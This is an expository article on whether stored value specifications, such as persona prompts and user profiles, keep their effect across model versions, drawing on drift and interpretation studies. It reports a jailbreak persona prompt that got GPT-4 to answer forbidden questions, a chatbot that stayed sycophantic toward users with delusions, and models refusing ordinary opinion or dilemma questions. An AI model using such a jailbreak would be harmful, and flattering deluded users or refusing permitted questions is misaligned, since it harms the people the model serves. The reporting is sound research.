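# Portability of value specifications across model versions and architectures

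## What a value specification is and what it means for one to be portable

A value specification is a stored description of someone's values or preferences that an AI system acts on or represents. It may be a paragraph of text or a list of numbers. Researchers write such descriptions to make a language model answer survey questions as a certain kind of person would, and developers of assistants store them so that the software can serve a particular user as that user wants. The description often remains in use after the model is replaced, because providers release new versions and retire old ones, and operators switch to cheaper models. The same text or numbers then go into a system on which nobody has tried them. A specification is portable to the extent that it keeps its meaning through such a change. It is not obvious what counts as keeping its meaning, because a description can keep its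 effect on a model while misrepresenting the person, or represent the person accurately while losing that effect.

### One person in three forms

Take an invented person, Ruth, a retired hospital nurse of 71 who puts privacy before convenience. A persona prompt is text that instructs a model to answer or act as a described person or character. Hers could run:

> You are Ruth, a 71-year-old retired nurse. You care more about your privacy than about convenience. Answer each question as Ruth would.

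*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists piloting surveys, replicating experiments and populating social simulations among the uses of persona prompts.

A user profile is a stored summary of one person's preferences or values that helps a model personalize its output. Here the model works for Ruth instead of imitating her:

> She is a retired hospital nurse who puts privacy before convenience. She would rather fill in a form by hand than let an app read her contacts, but she shares medical details freely with the clinicians who treat her.

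Ruth could write this herself, or software could infer it from her past choices. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested inference in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They gave one language model, the encoder, a set of ratings by a single person (whether a comment was toxic, for instance) and had it write a short description of the values that would explain them. A second model, the decoder, then predicted the same person's ratings of other items from that description alone. On the four large datasets, the best profiles kept over 70% of the information that the decoder could extract from the original ratings. Some information about the person is therefore lost when the profile is written, before anyone changes the model. Sorensen and colleagues also distinguish value profiles from demographics. Ruth's age and former job are demographic facts, and a reader who knows only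 those has to guess her views on privacy.

A value embedding represents values or preferences as a list of numbers. The most readable kind consists of scores on named scales, and one well-established set of scales comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. It distinguishes ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighbors, such as power and achievement, are compatible, while values far apart, such as stimulation and tradition, conflict. People differ in which of the ten they rank highest. The number ten is partly a convenience, and *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues,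 2012) treats the circle as a continuum and divides it into 19 values. Researchers have validated the theory in more than 80 countries, although *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* describes the results from Chinese samples as inconsistent.

To get Ruth's scores, a researcher would give her a questionnaire of short portraits of people and ask her to rate how similar each person is to her. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" as an example for conformity. GESIS, a social science institute, publishes a scoring rule for the 21-item version. Each value's score is the mean of its two or three items, preferably after reversing the scale so that higher numbers mean more similar. Ruth's scores might be self-direction 5.5, stimulation 2.0, hedonism 3.0, achievement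 3.5, power 1.5, security 5.0, conformity 4.0, tradition 3.5, benevolence 5.5 and universalism 5.0.

Privacy, Ruth's main concern, is missing from the list because it is not one of the ten values. The Common Cause Foundation's *Values Map* (2023) places it next to "Choosing own goals" and "Independent", which Schwartz and colleagues both count under self-direction, so the closest the list comes to recording her concern is a high self-direction score. A woman who travels alone and posts her whole life online could have the same ten scores as Ruth.

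### Inside the model

The numbers in other value embeddings have no names, and understanding them requires some knowledge of how a language model works. A model is a very large calculation whose settings, called weights, are learned in training and normally stay fixed during use. The context is all the input the model receives for a given response, such as instructions, a stored profile and the user's question. The model breaks this text into small pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of calculation that transform them. These intermediate lists are called activations, and their length is the embedding dimension. The model uses the final layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text.

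Persona prompts and user profiles enter a model through its context, so words seem like the natural format for moving values between models. Developers create a learned user vector, by contrast, by adjusting its numbers until a particular model predicts Ruth's choices well. A soft prompt is a related kind of learned vector that a model receives in place of words. Developers train it to produce a desired behavior in that model. A steering vector is a direction that an engineer adds to a model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a trait, which in Ruth's case might be caution with personal data.

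A value specification stored as a vector might have 4,096 entries, beginning 0.12, −0.87, 0.03. The entries have meaning only in combination with the weights of the model that developers made them for. A model with an embedding dimension of 3,584 cannot use the vector because the sizes don't match. A different model with 4,096 dimensions will run with it, even though training did not give those positions the same roles in that model. This failure is harder to notice because the model runs without an error.

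Training usually comes in stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of good replies, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. Preference optimization then shifts it toward replies that raters prefer. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from pairs of replies with one marked as better. A new version may repeat any of these stages, and they do not all affect a specification in the same way.

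Zhou and colleagues compared saved states of open models before and after training while varying 57 persona attributes one at a time. In OLMo-3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect of the persona in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks. Direct preference optimization (DPO) came closer to scaling every effect by the same factor. In the three model lines that the researchers followed through both stages, predicting the new effects by multiplying all the earlier ones by a single number left 22 to 31% of the error of assuming no change for DPO, compared with 63 to 97% for supervised fine-tuning. They acknowledge that small changes may be easier to approximate, though in OLMo-3 the two steps changed the effects by similar amounts. Three model lines of around seven billion parameters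 are weak evidence for a general rule, but if the pattern holds more widely, an update that redoes fine-tuning could alter which parts of Ruth's description matter most, while one that redoes only preference optimization would tend to strengthen or weaken them all together.

### Changing the model and nothing else

Behavior depends on three things: the model M, the specification S and the task T, which includes the wording of the question and the form of the answer. In symbols,

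behavior = f(M, S, T).

A change of model replaces the source model M with a target model M′ and leaves S and T unchanged. The target may be a later model of the same line (a version update) or one from another family or with another architecture (a replacement). Keeping S and T fixed matters because an operator who rewrites the prompt on the day of the upgrade can no longer tell which of the two changes altered the answers. A model's output is also often partly random, so the same M, S and T can give different results on two runs. A difference between M and M′ counts as behavior drift only if it is larger than this run-to-run variation, called replication variance.

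Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, use an equivalent notation for AI agents and separate three claims that operators tend to run together:

- The model performs well. This concerns M′ on its own.
- The specification improves the model. This compares f(M′, S, T) with f(M′, no specification, T).
- Behavior under the specification survives the change. This compares f(M′, S, T) with f(M, S, T).

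Only the claim that behavior survives is about portability, and it can be false while the others are true. Suppose Ruth's assistant receives twenty requests for her data from apps and companies. The old model refuses 6 of them without her profile and 12 with it. The new model is stronger on every public benchmark, and it refuses 11 without the profile and 18 with it. The new model is good, and the profile affects its behavior. But with the same profile, Ruth's assistant now responds differently to at least six of the twenty requests.

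### Preservation and fidelity

Whether Ruth should mind depends on what she would have done herself. Preservation means the target model behaves under the specification as the source model did. Fidelity means the model's behavior under the specification matches the person or values described.

Suppose Ruth would have refused 16 of the twenty requests. The old model refused 12 of those 16 and no others, so it allowed four that she would have refused. The new model refuses all 16 and wrongly refuses two more. Agreement with Ruth has risen from 16 requests to 18, while the two models disagree with each other on six. An audit that compared only the models would report a regression, even though the new model makes better use of the profile.

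For yes-or-no decisions, the share of cases on which two models disagree is at least the difference between their error rates and at most the sum. Any gain in fidelity therefore requires some loss of preservation. Equal error rates don't guarantee agreement either. Two models that each misjudge four of Ruth's requests might misjudge the same four and never disagree, or each misjudge a different four and disagree on eight.

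Preservation can also be perfect while fidelity is poor. Both models might treat "privacy before convenience" as a reason to withhold Ruth's medication list from her new cardiologist, despite the line in her profile about clinicians. The upgrade would then change nothing, and Ruth would be badly served before and after it. There is evidence that source models are often unfaithful. On a set of American survey questions, Zhou and colleagues found that models got the direction of differences between groups of people right only 57 to 70% of the time, compared with 95% agreement between two halves of the human respondents. A target model that copied such a source exactly would also copy its mistakes about people.

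Preservation is much easier to measure than fidelity, because it requires only the outputs of both models, while measuring fidelity requires asking Ruth or at least having a record of her own choices. Preservation is also sometimes what people want. A researcher who compares this year's simulated survey with last year's may prefer a stable error to an unannounced correction. But for an assistant that acts on Ruth's behalf, there seems to be little reason to treat the old model's behavior as the standard, except as a substitute when nobody has asked her what she wants.

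### What "keeping its meaning" could require

Claims that a specification "transfers" can rest on quite different requirements. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. The target model accepts the input. Ruth's profile passes with practically any model that takes text. A vector of the wrong length fails.

2. Effects have the same direction. To measure an effect, Zhou and colleagues ask the same question twice, changing one attribute of the persona, and compare the log odds of the answers, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two options. If stating that privacy matters to Ruth makes the source model more likely to refuse a request, it should make the target model more likely to refuse as well. Between the base and trained versions of the seven models they studied, effects generally did keep their direction.

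3. Effects have the same size. This is far more demanding. In the same comparison the average effect after training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its size in the base model.

4. Decisions are the same. Equal effects do not secure this, because the outcome also depends on where each model starts. Suppose that the privacy statement raises the log odds of refusing by 2 in both models. If the source model starts at 0, an even chance, it ends at 2 and refuses with a probability of 88%. If the target model starts at −3, it ends at −1 and refuses with a probability of 27%. The profile has moved both equally, and they will usually do opposite things.

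5. The person would still endorse the result. Here the standard is Ruth herself and no longer the old model.

The order reflects ambition more than logical dependence. Two models can reach the same decisions through effects of different sizes, as long as those effects leave both models on the same side of the line between refusing and allowing in each case. Ruth might endorse decisions that differ from the old ones, as she would in most of the six cases where her two assistants decide differently. She might also reject decisions that have not changed. After a bad fall, she may want an alarm company to know where she is at any hour, and a profile that still puts privacy first would then misrepresent her on every model that uses it correctly.

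## Documented changes in model behavior between versions

Most research on how models change between versions involves no value specification. Researchers ask an earlier and a later model the same questions and compare the answers. In the notation above, they replace M with M′, keep T fixed and leave S empty. Their results therefore concern the model that would interpret a specification. Models have sometimes changed a great deal within a few months, in some cases without a change of name.

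### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. These models are now several generations old. The study used identical prompts for both versions and a low temperature of 0.1, which makes output less random.

One task was to decide whether a number is prime. The prompt asked the model to think step by step and then answer yes or no, and the test used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also stopped showing its work, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, the length of "[No]".

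The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that a change in behavior is not the same as a loss of capability, because a model may still be able to solve a problem even if a particular prompt no longer gets it to do so. They also noted that the study had at first tested only prime numbers. On such a test, a model that checks nothing scores 100% if it calls every number prime and zero if it calls every number composite.

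A later version of the study includes the composite numbers, and its results partly support the objection. The June GPT-4 called almost 99% of the numbers composite, so its 51% accuracy is about what it would have scored on a balanced test by always giving the same answer. The March version seems to have done more than guess, since it classified most primes and most composites correctly. When Chen and colleagues checked its reasoning on eight randomly chosen numbers, they found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions right. When they removed the request to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a gap of 9 points instead of 33. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from the June version's failure to carry out the steps that the prompt asked for. The experiment does not show whether a differently worded prompt would have restored them.

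The coding results fit the objection better. In March, 52% of GPT-4's solutions to a set of programming problems ran and passed the tests unedited. In June only 10% did, because the new version put formatting marks around its code that made the file invalid. With the extra text removed, the success rate was 52% in March and 70% in June. The June version wrote correct code more often, but its output was less usable for software that passed it on unedited. An update can also fix a formatting mismatch. Chen and colleagues tested a ready-made question-answering program whose prompt demanded a fixed output format. The program gave the exact correct answer 1.2% of the time with the March GPT-4, partly because the model did not follow the format, and 37.8% of the time with the June version.

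The distinction between behavior and capability matters less to an operator with a stored specification than to someone ranking models, because the operator keeps the same text and gets whatever behavior it now produces. The distinction still matters when repairing the specification, because new wording can recover a changed behavior but not a lost capability.

Chen and colleagues also gave the models 1,506 questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March but only 22.1% in June. In the paper's example of a June refusal, it said that an AI has no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 still answered almost everything, but 27% of its opinions changed. To measure how much of that was chance, the researchers ran each version twice. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so the change between versions was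 much larger than the variation between repeated runs. None of these prompts assigned a persona. GPT-4 might have answered the same questions in June if told to answer as Ruth, but the study did not test this.

The study's instruction-following tests are the part closest to value specifications, since a persona prompt is itself an instruction. When asked to put a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The rate fell because the June version, though it used the brackets, capitalized the first letter of the answer. When asked not to write "sorry" or "as an AI model", it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. Compliance with simple formatting instructions, such as adding a comma after each word, changed by no more than 4 points when the researchers gave them one at a time, but it fell by 24 points for one pair of instructions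 and by 9 for another. Ruth's profile also combines instructions, asking for caution with apps and openness with clinicians. Formatting is very different from values, but the result is a reason to test a profile as a whole and not only line by line.

Other monitoring from the same period found less change. In *ChatLog* (2023), Tu and colleagues automatically recorded ChatGPT's responses over time. Most of the shifts they reported on common benchmarks were below 5%, according to Chen and colleagues. The size of measured drift depends heavily on the task, and several of Chen and colleagues' tasks were sensitive to small differences in format.

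### Values across generations

Newer studies look at traits closer to values and cover more models. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks related to trustworthiness. Fan, Li and colleagues were concerned that developers quote such scores for a whole release line as if the model had not changed. They used three prompt templates per benchmark, for a total of 180 evaluations and 36,000 individual decisions. The average absolute change between neighboring generations was well above what chance would produce if nothing had changed, even when any one benchmark or release line was left out. Some change was to be expected, so the main practical lesson is that a score from one generation is poor evidence about the next.

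*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured 106 models on Schwartz's ten values, sending each model 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios. Because models often contradict themselves on subjective questions, the study treated each model's values as a spread of answers instead of a single point. In one preliminary test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted the emoji in social media posts, five times per post and with randomness set low. Their answers were inconsistent on more than half of the posts.

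Zhang and colleagues' results include an old and a much newer model from OpenAI, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1. Stimulation ranks first among the values of both models, while self-direction and hedonism swap second and third place. The researchers also give each model a distance score. The global human baseline scores 0.53, GPT-3.5-turbo 1.08 and GPT-4.1 1.03. The differences between developers are larger, with Doubao 1.5 at 0.54 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.51. This suggests that switching to another company's model can change default values more than years of updates within one line. The evidence is indirect, because two models can be equally far from the human baseline in different directions, and one pair of OpenAI models is a small sample of version updates.

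Evidence from other work is mixed. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) presented short moral scenarios to models on six platforms and found that, with few exceptions, moral profiles were stable within and across models. Naser's *Tracing Moral Value Drift across Large Language Model Generations and Their Societal Implications* (2026) traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) points out that neither Naser nor Chen and colleagues state how small a change their measurements could detect. His calibrated test is meant to fill that gap.

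The findings of stability and change can both be true. A broad profile can stay the same while many particular answers change, because gains and losses within one category cancel out. Ruth's ten scores do not cover privacy, so a model could keep its profile on all ten values and still treat her data quite differently after an update.

### Changes under an unchanged name

An operator usually reaches a hosted model through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to the model, and each request includes the model's name. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version, so an operator can receive an update without choosing it. Other names refer to a pinned checkpoint, a saved set of weights that the provider has promised not to change. Using a pinned name prevents unchosen version updates, but the provider can still change the serving layer, which is the software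 that routes each request, applies safety filters and selects words from the model's probabilities.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) audited how chatbots respond to users with delusional beliefs. Across more than 1,000 conversation turns, they found that ChatGPT-5 was less likely than its predecessor, ChatGPT-4o, to reinforce a delusion, though it remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back. They also tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. Kaplan reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed by the second test. The API name was an alias, so the two tests may have reached different versions of the model. Two test dates are too few to show whether the change lasted, but an operator who relied on the first result would have been wrong about how the model behaved two months later.

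*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found changes in model behavior under a pinned model name. The study puts moral dilemmas to models in many equivalent forms to separate a model's judgment from its reaction to the form of the question. Models react to the order of the possible answers and to the wording of the question. For example, a model that says yes to "Do you approve?" should say no to "Do you oppose?", but models often fail to do so.

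Huang sent matched prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June 2026 and again seven weeks later, with the model's optional reasoning switched off. The order effect shrank by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091, a change that a single summary figure could have hidden. The wording effect was −0.273 both times. The estimate for the order effect rests on only 11 matched groups of prompts and is imprecise, but two larger comparisons gave reductions of 41% to 48%.

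Both effects depend on how a question is asked, so they do not show that the model's moral positions changed. They can still change its decisions. If the prompt for Ruth's assistant always lists "share" before "refuse", a weaker order effect will change how often the assistant shares her data, even if the model gives privacy the same weight as before.

Over the same period, the model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary cases. When Huang requested a low level of reasoning, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in none in August.

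Nobody outside Anthropic, which makes Claude, knows what caused the changes. The company states in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model name, but that the serving layer can change and may produce "minor differences". Huang's data do not show which mechanism in the serving layer changed, and Huang found no notice from Anthropic about the changes.

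Other models in the study were steadier. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer to identical prompts sent weeks apart 97.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer only 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days, yet its average position on the dilemmas moved by just 0.001. If 10% of answers changed after an update, that would be good evidence of drift in Sonnet 4.5 but no evidence of drift in Luna. Operators therefore have to measure replication variance separately for each model.

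Software between the operator and the model can also introduce changes. Huang intercepted requests from several command-line developer tools and found that the tools add their own text. By default, the Claude tool added more than 17,000 characters of software engineering instructions to each question, along with descriptions of 30 tools. A later release of one of these command-line tools changed how it numbered its messages. An operator who updates such a tool changes the context around Ruth's profile but not the profile, and may then blame the model for the result.

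### Which stages of training set a model's values

The effect of retraining on a model's values depends on which training stage the provider repeats. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tracked the values that models express during post-training. They found that supervised fine-tuning generally sets those values and that later preference optimization rarely realigns them. In a controlled test with synthetic preference data, the outcome also depended on the optimization method, even when the data were similar.

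Taken at face value, this means that an operator should expect default values to shift more in a version with new fine-tuning than in one with only a new round of preference optimization. Zhou and colleagues' results on persona effects are consistent with this, since fine-tuning changed those effects unevenly and preference optimization mostly rescaled them. The guidance is hard to use with commercial models because outsiders seldom learn what a provider has retrained. Chen and colleagues complained in 2023 that it was opaque when and how OpenAI updated its models. "Rarely" also allows for exceptions. A provider that wanted to make a model more cautious about personal data could presumably do so at the preference stage by choosing examples for that purpose.

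### Negative flips

An average score can hide negative flips, which are items that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff et al., 2024) used the term for language models and proposed a way to train updates that cause fewer of them. The concern was that people learn what a model can do, and a new version that fails at a familiar task upsets their expectations even if it is better overall.

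Suppose Ruth has recorded what she would have decided on 100 requests for her data. The old version of her assistant agreed with her on 80 of them, and the new version agrees on 84. At least two quite different updates would produce those figures:

| Requests | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 80 | 70 |
| Right before, wrong after (negative flips) | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong before, right after | 4 | 14 |
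| Wrong before and after | 16 | 6 |
| Total right after the update | 84 | 84 |

Update A only corrects mistakes. Update B changes 24 decisions: it corrects 14, but the other ten used to match what Ruth wants and now go against it. If those ten are all requests for her location, she has good reason to want the old version back, even though fidelity rises by four points with either update. Preservation is 96% for A and 76% for B, but it counts B's corrections against it as well as its new mistakes, so an operator needs the full table to tell them apart.

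Real updates can resemble B. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions from the American medical licensing exam fell by only 0.8 points between March and June 2023, while 27.9% of its answers changed. Some of those changes replaced one wrong answer with another, so the exact share of negative flips can't be calculated from these figures, but it lies between 0.8% and about 14% of the questions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% and 12.2% of its answers changed, so its share of negative flips was between 4.2% and 8.2%.

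Most operators have nothing like a medical exam's answer key for one person's values, so they can count how many decisions changed but not how many of the changes were mistakes.

### A changed reader and a changed effect

This evidence shows that models change between versions, sometimes without notice, but it does not by itself show that a specification's effect changes. Testing for that requires running both versions with and without the specification and comparing the difference it makes in each. Nearly all the studies above ran their models without a specification.

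Chen and colleagues' study contains a partial exception. They tested GPT-4 on 100 sensitive questions it was not supposed to answer, first plainly and then with a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. This one takes the form of a persona prompt, telling the model to play an unfiltered, amoral chatbot. In March GPT-4 directly answered 21% of the questions without the persona and 78% with it. In June the figures were 5% and 31%.

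The persona's effect fell by more than half in percentage points, from 57 to 26. In log odds, the measure that Zhou and colleagues use for persona effects, it fell from about 2.6 to 2.1, and with only 100 questions a difference of that size could easily be chance. An unchanged effect in log odds would have raised the June version from 5% to about 41%, not very far from the observed 31%. On this reading, the update mainly lowered the model's baseline and left the persona's effect almost as strong as before, though anyone who used the prompt still got very different results.

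One hostile persona is weak evidence of how a profile like Ruth's would fare, because OpenAI had every reason to defend against that persona. Conversely, a new version could answer every plain question as the old one did but follow a profile less closely. Comparing the two models without a profile would not detect the change.

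## Natural language as an interface between models

Because models change this often, people who store values for them want a format that outlasts any one model. The usual proposal is ordinary language. The argument for it combines several claims, some much stronger than others.

### The case for text

Any language model accepts text, whatever its embedding dimension, so developers can build storage for values without knowing which model will use it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* describes such a design. A server passes preferences between AI applications such as ChatGPT and the software that stores a user's memories, regardless of how developers built either one. It provides the model with tools to define how the preferences are organized, search them and update them. Text almost certainly works as input to every language model, but accepting the input is only the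 weakest form of portability.

People can also read a text, correct it and object to it. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes that software for recommending films or products should represent each user by a summary in words instead of a vector. The summary would be short and clear enough for the user to review and edit, and recommendations would depend on it alone, so editing it would change them. In one hypothetical example, the software infers from a user's ratings that she likes films about prison and dislikes romantic comedies. She deletes the mention of prison films and writes that she enjoys the more refined romantic comedies, and the suggestions change from *The Waterboy* and *Felon* to *Roman Holiday* and *Arrival*. A list of 4,096 numbers cannot give users this kind of control. After her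 fall, Ruth would only need to add "The alarm company may know where I am at any hour."

Radlinski and colleagues name portability as a benefit of their proposal, since a person could keep a text summary of their preferences outside any one service, decide which services receive it, and copy it into a new one instead of starting over. Shah, South and colleagues (2025) make this central to the Human Context Protocol, which they propose in *Robust AI Personalization Controls*. Preferences would form a separate layer that the user governs. Each service would get only the access it needs, and the user could withdraw that access at any time. For example, a user could let a pharmacy's assistant see only her medical preferences. In another version of the paper, *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, they argue that the protocol would make switching services easier and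 so increase competition.

Platforms mostly infer preferences from behavior and keep the results. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop on the protocol, argues that these short-term signals do not represent people's real goals and constraints. Much of the relevant information is also in services such as Gmail and Slack. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, therefore recommend guaranteeing user-authorized AI applications access to it, so that competitors can build on the same data.

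However, a user who owns the text may still depend on a cloud provider. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) addresses the objection that people who gather their own data usually send it to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so one company sees everything, whereas previously each platform saw only a fragment. The paper describes this as a transitional problem and predicts that the work will move to users' own devices, with the cloud as a fallback. Until then, people who value privacy over convenience have reason to hesitate.

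The most ambitious claim is that later models may interpret the same text better. Radlinski and colleagues relied on something like it in 2022, when they cited GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA as evidence that software could soon work from written summaries. If they were right, a profile in words can become more useful with each upgrade, while a vector made for old weights cannot. But any such gain in fidelity would mean some loss of preservation, because the new model would interpret the text differently from the old one.

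### One principle, several readings

Different models may interpret the same text differently, because a short statement of values covers very few of the cases in which a model will have to apply it. In the other cases, the model relies on its training, which differs from one model to the next.

Suppose Ruth's profile contains the principle "Respect the user's autonomy." She takes a blood thinner to prevent strokes, but since her fall she has been afraid of bleeding, and she asks her assistant to cancel the repeat prescription. Consider two possible replies:

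- Reply A cancels the prescription and confirms that it has done so.
- Reply B tells her that stopping raises her risk of a stroke, offers to arrange a call with her cardiologist, and cancels only if she confirms.

One model might favor A because Ruth has made a decision and B second-guesses it. Another might favor B because it counts a choice as autonomous only if the person knows what is at stake. A third might treat the principle as inapplicable, since both replies leave the decision with her, and choose B for safety reasons. A model that gave more weight to her nursing career might assume that she already knows the risk and favor A.

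None of these models has misread the sentence, because it does not specify whether respecting autonomy means doing what Ruth asks or making sure she knows the relevant facts before she decides, or how serious a risk must be before the assistant should raise it. The principle still rules out some replies, and all four models would presumably reject one that claimed to cancel the prescription but secretly kept it active. But it permits a wide range of behavior, including different ways of handling Ruth's request.

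### How often models agree about the same text

The example contains two separate disagreements, one over whether the principle applies and one over which reply it favors if it does. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They studied Inverse Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model takes a large set of human choices between pairs of AI responses and writes a list of principles that would explain them. They call this list a constitution.

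The researchers used three collections of human choices (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM) and six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1). They sampled ten principles written by each model and had all six models apply all of them. For each pair of responses, a model labeled each principle as favoring one response, favoring the other or not applying. As a baseline, they had the same model apply the same principles repeatedly.

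| Question | Same model, repeated runs | Different models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the principle apply? | 87.0% agreement | 82.8% agreement | 4.2 points |
| Which response does it favor, if both say it applies? | 80.5% agreement | 72.2% agreement | 8.3 points |

Most of this disagreement already exists within a single model. Different models disagreed about which response a principle favored in 27.8% of cases, but two runs of one model disagreed in 19.5%, which is 70% as often. On whether a principle applied, two runs of one model disagreed 76% as often as different models did. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a substantial portion of the disagreement between models reflects genuine differences in interpretation, and their figures support a portion of roughly a quarter to a third. If an operator moved Ruth's profile to a new model and 28% of its judgments changed, it would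 be wrong to attribute all the changes to the move, because running the old model again might have changed 20%.

The excess of 8 points still deserves attention, because averages of this kind can conceal large differences. Suppose one model favors Reply A with probability p and another with probability q. Two runs of the first model disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two quantities from the third leaves

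(p − q)².

The excess disagreement is therefore approximately the squared difference between the models' tendencies, averaged over cases, assuming that repeated runs are independent and that both rows of figures come from the same mix of cases. An excess of 0.083 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.29, for example between a model that favors Reply A half the time and one that favors it 79% of the time. It could also arise if the two models had identical tendencies in 92% of cases and consistently opposite readings in the other 8%. In the first scenario, Ruth would find her new assistant somewhat more inclined to question her decisions in general. In the second, it would behave just as before except in one case out of twelve, where it would reliably do the opposite.

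The agreement rates also look better than they are, because models would sometimes agree by chance. Two models choosing a direction at random would agree half the time. Chance agreement on whether a principle applies is even higher, because many of the principles are narrow. Those included in the constitutions applied to only about 14% of the training cases on average. If the sampled principles were similarly narrow, two models that each marked a random 14% of cases as relevant would agree about 76% of the time, not far below the 82.8% that Clifford and colleagues observed.

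The five lowest rates of agreement on direction all involve GPT-5.4-nano, which the researchers describe as the weakest of the six models. Averaging their figures for individual pairs gives 66% for the pairs that include it and 75% for the rest. This mildly supports the hope that more capable models will converge on the same reading. All six were older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so agreement among the best current systems could be higher.

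Models from the same company did not clearly agree more than models from different companies. GPT-4o agreed with GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model, 76.0% of the time, with Gemini 2.5 Flash 78.4% and with DeepSeek v3.1 79.9%. The margins of error are 7 to 10 points, so the order is weak evidence of a real difference. The study on Schwartz's ten values found larger differences in default values between developers than between two OpenAI models, but no such pattern appears here in how models interpret a given principle.

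How far these results carry over to values is uncertain, because many of the principles concern style, such as a preference for bullet points or for more specific hashtags. Models might well agree less about values such as autonomy than about style.

### When several principles apply at once

Models that agree on each principle separately still have to combine them. Ruth's profile might include both "Respect the user's autonomy" and "Protect the user's health" without specifying which takes priority when she cancels her prescription.

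Clifford and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping the principles fixed and changing only the way of reaching a decision. In one version, a language model read the whole constitution and chose a response. In the other, a simple program counted how many principles favored each response and took the majority. The two methods agreed on only 73.4% of choices. The model's choices matched the original human ones slightly more often, 64.5% of the time compared with 60.7%, but the researchers point out that some of this success belongs to the model and not to the constitution. It can decide which principles matter, supply criteria that the text omits and settle conflicts by its own preferences. They conclude that anyone who evaluates a constitution should evaluate it together with whatever applies it. (The models also derived different principles from the same human choices, which is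 a further problem for notes that one model writes and another reads.)

A longer document might leave fewer of these conflicts open. The OpenAI Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, contains general principles, specific rules and examples. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used the spec in a large test of how models handle conflicts between values. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use and had models write requests in which the two values conflict, which produced more than 410,000 scenarios. In one, a user asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs.

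Five OpenAI models answered a sample of the scenarios. Three evaluators (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the complete Model Spec with a request and a response. Each reasoned about possible violations before labeling the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Across 5,000 responses, Claude labeled 48.1% non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini. Claude and o3 agreed in 67.5% of cases, Claude and Gemini in 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini in 76.8%.

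The researchers report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 means raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. Evaluators who flagged responses at random at the same rates would have agreed about 52% of the time. The actual evaluators agreed 72% of the time on average, which is a little over two-fifths of the way from 52% to 100%.

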